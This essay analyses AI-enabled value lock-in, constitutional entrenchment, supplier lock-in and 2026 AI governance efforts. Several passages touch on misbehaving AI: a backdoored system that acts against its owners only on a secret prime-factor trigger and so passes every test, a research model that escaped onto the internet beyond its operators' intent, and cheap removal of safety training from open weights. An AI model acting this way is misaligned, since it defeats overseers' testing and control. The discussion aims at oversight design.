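MacAskill expects competition between countries to weaken because AI could make a small lead grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simplified example in which two economies follow the same accelerating path, with one a step ahead. After one step, the leader is 20 times as large as its rival, and after two, about 150 times. The calculation assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader or buy from it. But Chinese AI models have stayed within months of American ones despite far less compute, which suggests that ideas spread quickly. Hanson has long doubted that one power could pull so far ahead.

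Rivals might also lock themselves in by agreement. MacAskill describes two countries that program their automated armies to obey a treaty, with each country checking the other's programs. The treaty could then bind them even if both came to regret it. This checking is essential, and would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside.

### Won't values change as they always have?

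In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz retells a debate in which Hanson argues that views on family, work and religion have changed greatly throughout history and that we should expect them to keep changing. In his own essay, Hanson adds that cities and firms can outlive their members but often change their values, and that software can in principle last forever but still "rots".

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that history is slowing down. His better argument is that technology could remove particular causes of change, such as death and foreign competition. Software stops working mostly because the machines and programs around it change, so a regime that stopped all change might also prevent its software from failing. Firms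 and cities are poor guides to an institution that could restart its founders, but they are the only long-lived institutions anyone has been able to study.

A more hopeful objection is that values might converge. If careful thinkers eventually agree about what is good, whatever values they start with, early choices would matter much less. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that institutions could be stabilised around many different sets of values, but they concede that convergence would make this false for institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously. It would remain true of institutions that banned the necessary thinking. Convergence therefore protects against lock-in only if those in power allow people, or AI systems, to follow arguments to unwelcome conclusions.

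### Can anyone build an AI that stays faithful?

The most serious gap in the argument is that nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues said in 2023 that this problem was unsolved, and nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that it has been solved since. The OpenAI research model that got onto the internet in September went beyond what its operators intended. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code a biased instruction, it changed its conclusions even though its estimates hardly moved. An AI judge this sensitive to the wording of its instructions could reverse how a constitution is applied without anyone altering the text.

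Testing has limits too. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but if the result is large enough, nobody has a practical way to recover them from it. An AI system could behave perfectly until it saw the two prime factors of a particular large number, then act against its owners. Testers could not produce those factors, so the system would pass every test. They would have to find the plan in the system's program, or have another system monitor it whenever it received unfamiliar input.

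Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI would not need to be more capable than people, and a regime without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check it. The founders might also accept an AI that only roughly shared their values, since human successors would be imperfect too. This is reasonable as a claim about what might eventually be feasible, and the failures of 2026 do not refute it, because they came from companies competing to release products, not from an institution with centuries to work on the problem. But on this account, a regime would have to become dominant before it could use the methods that would make it stable.

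If AI alignment proves unsolvable, ordinary politics may not return. Finnveden and colleagues think that people who kept building more capable AI would more likely end up ruled by misaligned systems. The founders' values would then be lost, and no one else would have a say in how they were governed.

### How much could this century settle?

If lock-in is possible, it could become likely given enough time. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that the world enters a state it will never leave. The chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. *AGI and Lock-in* gives this kind of argument for expecting some features of society to stabilise eventually. If the yearly chance instead fell to almost zero and stayed there, something must already have stabilised enough to rule those states out. This reasoning leaves open which features would become fixed, and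 whether that would happen this century or in a thousand years.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could come soon. He sees a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years, and expects the means of lock-in to follow in quick succession. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control.

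Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future has an even chance of being excellent or worthless. Events that moved the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, would reduce the variance by a third, and so would a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely. The estimate is therefore compatible both with many events that each shift the odds a little and with a single takeover that decides everything.

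MacAskill gives the figure as his own view and does not calculate it from the separate mechanisms. The estimate depends on AGI arriving, AI staying faithful to some person or group, and that person or group wanting to control the distant future and being able to. Doubt about any of these conditions is a reason to expect a smaller reduction. Even on his estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century.

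## Should anything be locked in?

In 1861, Congress approved an amendment to the American Constitution that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began weeks afterwards, and too few states ratified the amendment. In 1865, Americans instead amended the Constitution to forbid slavery. If institutions of the kind that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe are feasible, one of them could have enforced the 1861 amendment indefinitely, had it been ratified.

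### The case for keeping the future open

Serious thinkers have defended moral views that now look appalling. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, slavery went largely unquestioned until religious dissenters began campaigning against it in the eighteenth century. MacAskill infers that we probably hold beliefs that later generations will find just as bad. We can't be sure which ones, though the belief that our treatment of farm animals is acceptable is an obvious candidate. A permanent decision would prevent people from acting on what they learn later.

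This argument requires later opinions to be better than ours, not merely different. If values only drift, people in 2300 will disagree with us without knowing any more about right and wrong. Opponents of slavery used evidence and argument, including books by people who had escaped it, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. If he is right, there is less to gain by waiting for wiser successors.

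Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, "option value". Suppose a country is considering a permanent clause that denies AI systems any legal rights, and researchers expect to find out within 20 years whether these systems can suffer. The researchers think there is an 80% chance that the systems cannot. If they cannot, the clause is worth 100 units, because it prevents lawsuits over switching machines off. If they can, it does 300 units of harm.

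- Adopt the clause now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- Wait, and adopt it only if the systems cannot suffer: 0.8 × 100 = 80

Waiting is worth 60 units more than deciding now, before subtracting the losses from delay. If the country loses 2 units for each year without the clause, it loses 40 over the 20-year wait, so waiting is still better by 20. If it loses more than 3 units a year, it should decide now.

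The research might also be wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, the 80 units fall to 66, and waiting is worthwhile only if each year of delay loses the country less than 2.3 units. If no research could settle the question, waiting would only lose the country value.

The choice is often between a permanent rule and a temporary one, and an ordinary law can reduce the drawbacks of delaying a permanent decision. Parliament could deny AI systems rights for 20 years and then repeal the law if research supported granting them, although any systems that could suffer would have suffered in the meantime.

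### The case for permanence

In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, even laws that departed from the constitution. The constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority, and the Nazis got that majority after arresting or driving out the Communist members and intimidating others. Because the constitution left every option open to such a majority, it also let that majority take away later choices. Germans who changed their minds in 1937 had no peaceful way to act on it.

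Some bans are worth little unless they last. Suppose a treaty prohibits a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each generation has a 5% chance of repealing it. The ban has only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that many groups could agree to rule out such catastrophes permanently, because even one would be too many. A permanent ban could also be a mistake, since nuclear explosives, for example, might one day be the best way to deflect an asteroid. But people who regretted the ban would still be alive to look for another solution.

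MacAskill observes in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence that failing to lock in your values "might seem morally reckless", since fascists might take over later. He adds that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. People of almost any persuasion would therefore be tempted to lock in their values, but the argument is no reason to trust them to do so.

### Two constitutional answers

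West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, was partly a response to the Nazi takeover of 1933. Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. Parliament can change most of the rest with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, and has done so dozens of times.

Lawyers call a provision like this an entrenchment clause. It protects principles, but judges still have to decide what they mean. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned or letting them challenge it in court. Three judges dissented because they thought the amendment violated the protected principles. No German government since 1949 has tried to abolish democracy, so nobody knows whether the clause would stop one that did. Under Article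 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers dispute how far that constitution could depart from the old principles.

Thomas Jefferson took nearly the opposite view. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that one generation has no right to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that. He argued that the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and corrupt representatives make repeal difficult, so a law's survival does not show that people accept it. Under his rule, a law would lapse unless its supporters won a vote to keep it.

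Madison replied that a country might be left without a government each time its constitution expired, and that people would be afraid to invest if their property rights were about to lapse. He also pointed out that a debt can pay for things that benefit later generations. Under Jefferson's rule, good and bad laws alike would have expired unless voters renewed them. The US Constitution's clause on returning escaped slaves would have come up for renewal around 1807, and its guarantee of free speech in 1810.

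Jefferson's figure of 19 years also depends on people dying. If medicine stopped ageing, or if digital minds could vote, half the original voters might never be gone, and by his reasoning their laws would then never have to expire.

### Change only by approved routes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take a middle position, saying it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For instance, AI guards might refuse to help a general cancel an election but obey any law that the new parliament passed. They warn that building such an institution could require some of the same methods as locking in specific values, so its builders would have to leave out anything that prevented moral progress.

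Much then depends on who can use the approved routes. In 1959 about two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to give women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two-thirds agreed to it. Voting did correct the mistake, but the women it harmed could not vote in either referendum.

Digital minds would make the problem worse. In a country with 10 million voters, someone who legally made 11 million voting copies of their own mind could win every election. An institution that guarded only the vote count would protect that result. To prevent it, the institution would also have to guard the rule on who may vote, which people might later have good reason to change.

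Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed core for AI models themselves. Developers would train models to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which no user's preferences could override. Models could still adapt to different values within those limits. The core would be "non-negotiable" for users but not permanent, because developers could retrain a model.

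The limit on lawbreaking shows how hard it is to choose a core. Kazeev and Phan say they are defending predictable, impartial rules and do not claim that every statute is just. That still leaves open whether a model should help plan a sit-in like those at segregated lunch counters in 1960.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed deciding what to make permanent only after a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then debate what a good future would be, and only then take irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Ord has suggested that this might take "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill perhaps a million years. In the interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He considers the delay a small loss because it would take up only 0.001% of a future lasting a billion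 years.

Enforcing the delay would be hard. Stocker argues that groups would be tempted to break the agreement because the first to settle the galaxy could gain so much, especially if they expected others to break it. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. Even making the world safe enough to start the reflection might require a world government to control nuclear weapons, and whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to answer.

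Ord would prefer a minimal set of binding international rules to a single world government. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, replies that banning a few dangerous acts is much easier than preventing irreversible change in general. He argues that small local choices add up within decades to changes that would be very expensive to undo, as the spread of cars and suburbs did. He adds that people might grow used to a static world, and that a small group could keep the long reflection going for ever if ending it required a strong consensus.

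This objection is strong against a pause on all irreversible change, but weaker against a pause on a few steps, such as sending probes to other stars. But a narrow pause would protect fewer options, because much of society could still change. A long reflection might also finish too late to matter. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that people will probably have settled what happens with AGI within a century or two, before a reflection lasting many centuries would end.

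Reflection might also fail to produce agreement. Stocker cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some genuine goods are incompatible. Athens valued broad political participation, while Sparta valued discipline and military service, and no society could have fully achieved both. MacAskill no longer seems to count on agreement either. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi consider the idea that society will very likely converge on a near-best form, but they don't find it strong enough to support the argument they are testing. Still, people could agree that slavery is wrong without agreeing on the best society, and reflection would be worth something even if it only ruled out terrible mistakes.

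The conditions of the debate could make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that engineering and commerce reward people for being right about the world, whereas without economic growth people could get richer only at others' expense, so they would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. It admits that MacAskill does not clearly rule out growth, and recommends that people reflect while the economy grows and humanity spreads into space. That would avoid the stagnation but allow some of the irreversible steps that the delay was meant to postpone.

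Finally, a delay would burden the people who live through it. Stocker counts 500 generations in 10,000 years, and asks why they should give up new technologies for descendants more remote from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. The burden depends on what they have to give up. Most people would hardly notice a ban on settling other galaxies, but they could die because of a ban on a new medical technology.

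### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible version. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they want to go.

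He contrasts this with designing a utopia, since past utopias often look dystopian now, and with fixing whichever problem is most urgent at the time. He thinks the second approach would not help people choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first. His provisional list of useful conditions includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

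Viatopia does not need a worldwide pause, so it avoids some of the objections to the long reflection. But MacAskill's list includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making viatopia's own structures hard to overturn, and these aims can conflict. For example, a ban on copying minds might protect elections but close off every future in which digital people flourish. The essay gives no way to weigh these aims against each other, so it does not yet settle the choice about AI that MacAskill uses to criticise the piecemeal approach.

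### Is a ban on lock-in itself locked in?

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, a constitutional rule that no rule may be permanent contradicts itself if it is permanent. But if it can be repealed, a majority can repeal it and then make its own power permanent. Germany's Basic Law has a similar gap, because Article 79 protects certain principles from amendment but does not list itself among the things it protects. A parliament might try to repeal the clause first and the principles afterwards, although most German lawyers think the clause implicitly protects itself.

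The rule "no rule may be permanent except this one" is consistent, and it is a mild form of lock-in. Suppose a society can choose among 100 legal systems, three of which forbid it from ever switching to another. Banning those three leaves it free to move among the other 97 indefinitely, whereas making any one system permanent rules out the other 99.

A ban on lock-in favours one value, openness. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that this value is controversial and that later generations may regret it. Under the ban, a religious community that was sure of its faith could never permanently protect it, and a society that had debated torture for a thousand years could never permanently prohibit it. MacAskill accepts that openness is a choice of values. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him saying that if lock-in will happen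 either way, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

Enforcement is a more serious problem than logic. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and promote reflection could cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill suggests that international law might stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that this could mean stopping people from moving to the countries they prefer, even though MacAskill hopes to learn which societies are better partly by letting people move freely.

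Permanent rules are easiest to defend when they are narrow, keep mistakes correctable, and can be enforced by many separate institutions. A guarantee of free elections fits that description fairly well, but a permanent clause denying AI systems rights does not, because no one could correct it if it proved wrong.

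## What keeps a course changeable?

A hospital can be legally free to leave its AI supplier and still be stuck, because its records are in the supplier's format and the nurses who used to do the work have retired. Collingridge preferred decisions that people could correct cheaply, but somebody usually has to pay in advance to make that possible. The right spending depends on the kind of lock-in. For example, a law that makes it easy to change supplier will not help if all the suppliers' systems give the same wrong answer.

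### Leaving a supplier

The European Union's Data Act has the most detailed rules on changing cloud provider, and they probably cover most AI that firms rent over the internet. Since 12 September 2025, a customer has been able to leave on no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge only what the move costs it, and after that it may charge nothing for the move. The provider may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

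In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing most of these duties for customised services and smaller providers under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. The proposal kept the ban on switching charges.

Portability has worked in simpler markets. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its prices after American firms became able, in 1993, to keep their toll-free numbers when they switched phone companies. But an AI service is harder to move than a phone number, which works the same way on any network. The Data Act lets customers take their data, including inputs and outputs, but probably not the provider's model, even if the provider tuned it on their records.

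Charges for moving data may also be a small part of the cost of switching providers. Suppose a firm stores a million gigabytes and its provider charges five cents a gigabyte to move them. The firm would pay $50,000 in charges, but $450,000 for six engineers on $150,000 a year to spend six months rewriting and retesting its programs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their fees for departing customers in early 2024, yet Britain's competition authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year. A right to move is also of little use if no other site can take the work, and sites suitable for training are scarce.

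Governments can add a supplier by building public compute, which researchers and small firms apply to use. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Switzerland used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a model whose weights, code and training methods anyone can examine. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a usable model, though it does not match the leading companies' models. Isambard-AI has only about 0.03% of the world's AI compute, and its chips will need replacing within years. Public compute also gives officials power over whose research goes ahead.

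### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models protect customers better than any right to switch, because a supplier cannot withdraw a copy that a customer already has. But the customer has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and fix faults that a supplier would otherwise handle.

The same permanence is dangerous if the model proves harmful. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5, the US government could not have retrieved them with its order of June 2026. Safety training offers limited protection, since people with the weights can train it away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained it out of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

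Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it easier for users to change course, but harder for everyone else to reverse the decision to publish. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage the model could do. A system that transcribes doctors' notes can do little, whereas one that could help someone make a dangerous virus might do a great deal. Developers can reduce the risk by first running a model as a closed service for some months and publishing its weights only if nothing alarming emerges, but rare dangers may take longer to appear.

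Escrow is a narrower remedy, which software buyers have used for decades. The supplier deposits a copy of the product with an independent firm, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. This gives the customer some of the security of open weights without releasing the model to everyone. But the deposit may be useless if the customer has never checked that the copy runs.

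### Expiry dates and exit terms

An expiry clause ends a law or contract on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Inaction, which usually keeps a rule in place, then ends it instead, as Jefferson wanted.

The US Patriot Act of 2001 had expiry dates that did little until people knew what they were voting on. The government used one of the act's temporary provisions, Section 215, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress renewed the provision several times with few changes. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and the next deadline, in June 2015, forced a decision. The provision lapsed for a day before Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection.

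Expiry dates can also end useful laws. An American law that protected companies when they shared warnings about cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025 during a budget dispute, despite broad support. Nor does an expiry date ensure that an agency can manage without the law or contract that expires. A tax office with no officers left will renew its AI contract whatever the evidence.

Exit terms deal with that problem earlier. Since January 2025, EU banks and other financial firms have had to keep tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Under US government guidance from April 2025, federal agencies' AI contracts are to contain protections against lock-in, including knowledge transfer and the portability of data and models. Suppliers may charge more for such contracts, and exit plans can go unread.

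An exit plan also differs from a backup. In October 2026, a power fault at one Google data centre in London disrupted card payments at the financial company Revolut across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). A six-month plan to change provider would not have helped customers trying to pay during the outage.

### Staff who can still do the work

Microsoft's email and office services failed for about a day in mid-November 2026. Canadian hospitals lost email, and a British union reported a "serious impact" on health care. CityNews attributes the failure partly to a surge of traffic when Microsoft's Teams service switched to its backup. A fallback that hasn't been tested under full load can therefore make an outage worse.

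WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the AI assistant Copilot went down with the other services. But Microsoft blamed an ordinary defect, and the outages at airlines, banks and government agencies that month did not show how people would manage without AI. AI's role in those outages is disputed. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), argued that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to patch many systems at once, and that this patching itself causes failures. Officials blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems, and said the outages were unconnected.

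The surest fallback for an AI system is people who still practise the work it does. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite navigation. The academy could resume because others had kept teaching the skill. Maintaining a skill costs money every year and has no visible benefit until something fails, so the funding is easy to cut.

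Switching off an AI system in a drill shows whether people can still do the work without it. Netflix became known for a program that randomly switched off the company's servers during working hours, which forced engineers to build services that could survive the loss. Public examples of organisations doing the same with AI are hard to find. A drill at a hospital could hurt someone rather than just interrupt a film, so a hospital has to start small and keep the AI ready to resume.

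### A health service buys an AI triage system

Suppose a health service in an EU country runs a telephone line that takes 3,000 calls a day. Nurses decide who needs an ambulance, who should see a doctor and who can stay at home. A nurse handles 40 calls a shift, so the line needs 75 shifts a day. An AI system could take 80% of the calls, leaving enough for 15 nurse shifts a day. At €400 a shift, the health service would save about €8.8 million a year, or €4.8 million after paying €4 million for the system.

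The contract runs for three years and does not renew automatically. The supplier must give a year's notice before withdrawing or replacing the model, and must hand over call records and decisions in a documented format. The supplier also deposits a copy of the model with a European escrow firm, because an American one would probably have to obey an order like the one that removed Fable 5. The health service keeps 1,000 past emergency calls that the supplier has never seen, with the right answers agreed by doctors.

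As a fallback, the service trains 45 ward nurses, who each work one shift a month on the line without AI. These 540 shifts a year cover about 2% of all calls and cost €216,000, less than 5% of the net saving. The AI is run on recordings of the same calls afterwards, so managers can check it against the nurses' answers instead of relying on the system's own error reports.

If the AI fails, 15 of these nurses join the 15 already on duty. Together they can handle 1,200 calls a day, or 40% of the total. Receptionists therefore ask every caller a few fixed questions, such as whether they have chest pain or trouble breathing, and put the most urgent through to a nurse while the others wait. In a two-week outage, each ward nurse would work about five extra shifts, which the wards could probably manage, but a three-month outage would require new staff. The telephones must also run on a different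 cloud from the AI so that callers can still reach the nurses.

The board votes on renewal at a **review date** two years in, while it still has a year to arrange something else. It also reviews the system whenever the supplier changes the model, because a fixed date alone could come too late. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, two years would bring as much change as 20 do now.

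Six months before the vote, the service runs an exit test. It switches the AI off for a day in one region and measures how long emergency callers wait, and it runs a rival system on the 1,000 hidden calls. If the current system misses 30 emergencies and the rival misses 35, the difference could easily be chance, and the board can treat the rival as a real alternative. If the rival misses 90, or the nurses cannot cope without the AI, the service is locked in for now. The board then has 18 months to train more people or find another supplier, and should do so even if it is happy with the current system.

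These figures are invented, and in a real service a 40% fallback might leave callers waiting too long. The exit test would at least reveal this before the contract ran out.

### Keeping beliefs open to correction

The nurses' practice shifts also guard against everyone trusting one system's judgement. A second AI model from another developer could do part of that job more cheaply. Microsoft already offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot, though it does so to give customers a choice, not to safeguard public opinion.

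Using two models protects people only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong one time in ten, and half of its errors come from faulty text that both were trained on, so both make those errors together. Both will then be wrong at least five times in a hundred, compared with one time in a hundred if their errors were independent. People who see the two models agree may be more confident in the error than if they had asked only one.

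Randomised tests could show whether a model is changing what its users believe. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, while others kept the usual one. Over three months the two groups saw quite different posts, but their political attitudes did not measurably diverge. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual feed during the study, which may have affected the comparison.

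Comparable tests do not appear to be routine for chatbots, partly because they have to be large. If half of users hold some belief, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points requires about 9,800 people in each group. The company also has to cooperate, and it could use the results to make its product more persuasive. Consent is another concern. In 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum, then dropped their plans to publish after the forum's members found out.

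### Whom may a powerful AI obey?

A government that uses a variety of models and tests them is still in danger if one person controls the army's AI. Developers could train models to refuse orders that would help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes this rule and applies it to requests from Anthropic itself.

A written rule against helping with coups is weak evidence of what a model will do under pressure. It also gives the model, or whoever trained it, influence over which governments count as legitimate. An AI that refused to serve after a disputed election might be protecting democracy or blocking the rightful winner. Anyone with the model's weights could probably remove the rule, so publishing the weights to reduce dependence on suppliers would weaken this protection.

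Control can also be divided between people. Banks and nuclear forces have long required two people to authorise certain acts, and an AI company could do the same for changes to its most powerful models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the idea to countries, proposing that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply be spread across democracies and that access to the best AI stay open to many parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, presumably because whoever was ahead afterwards would have little reason to sign. Spreading the hardware would cost more than concentrating it where electricity is cheap, and would give thieves more sites to attack.

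### Outside auditors

Someone has to check that such limits exist in the software as well as on paper. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says these fit on a single page. The companies will monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all three.

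*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair when a company chooses and pays its own examiner.

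On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

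Apollo will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers' intentions. A model could pass this check while remaining loyal to a developer who wanted to seize power. To detect this, auditors would have to look for instructions and secret loyalties that the company's own leaders might have added. Auditors can publish what they find, which may embarrass a company into stopping, but they cannot order it to stop.

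### How far have the plans to slow down got?

Altman's promise responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. By early December, companies had made the most visible progress on evaluators.

AI development shows little sign of slowing so far. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give, and METR's staff disagreed on some points. Only about six weeks of the data came after Amodei's essay, so this is a poor test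 of whether his proposal can work, but it does show how fast Anthropic was moving when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI itself decided both to begin and to end its 2026 training pauses.

Amodei has since written a second essay setting out five elements he thinks any AI law should contain. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that he presents them as a minimum and opposes broad federal limits on what else legislators may require. If enacted, such a law could bind companies that never signed the accord. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, is due to report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

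Progress between the United States and China has mostly consisted of talks. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A warning channel could prevent one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it does not oblige either to switch anything off.

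Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could matter a great deal in a crisis, but neither side has announced a way to check it, and a human who approves whatever the system recommends would satisfy the wording. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of cooperation but no major breakthrough. At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).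 The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of these initiatives had created a binding power to reverse course. A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation, and either government could leave the dialogue whenever it liked. Governments did use binding powers in 2026, but those powers came from outside these initiatives. The United States forced Fable 5 off the market in June with a direct order, and on 16 November its Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Washington can use these powers to stop a company or hold back a rival, but nobody outside the United States can use them to slow down the United States.

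### Shared control that might not end

A treaty could give several countries joint power to stop dangerous AI development. Each could then hold back without fearing that the others would race ahead, provided inspectors could find hidden data centres. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous activities, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place.

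Countries did later agree on a narrower treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. It recognised five nuclear powers and committed the other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and the same five countries still have their special status. The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states small, which is a large benefit. A similar AI treaty might prevent a race, but it might also fix for generations which countries may build the most capable systems.

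A right to leave a treaty lets countries change course, but it can also undo the treaty's protection. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could keep inspections going indefinitely but let the power to halt development lapse every five years unless most members, including some without advanced AI, voted to renew it. Countries would then have to keep agreeing that the halt was worthwhile. They would also know when a race might restart, and some would quietly prepare for it.
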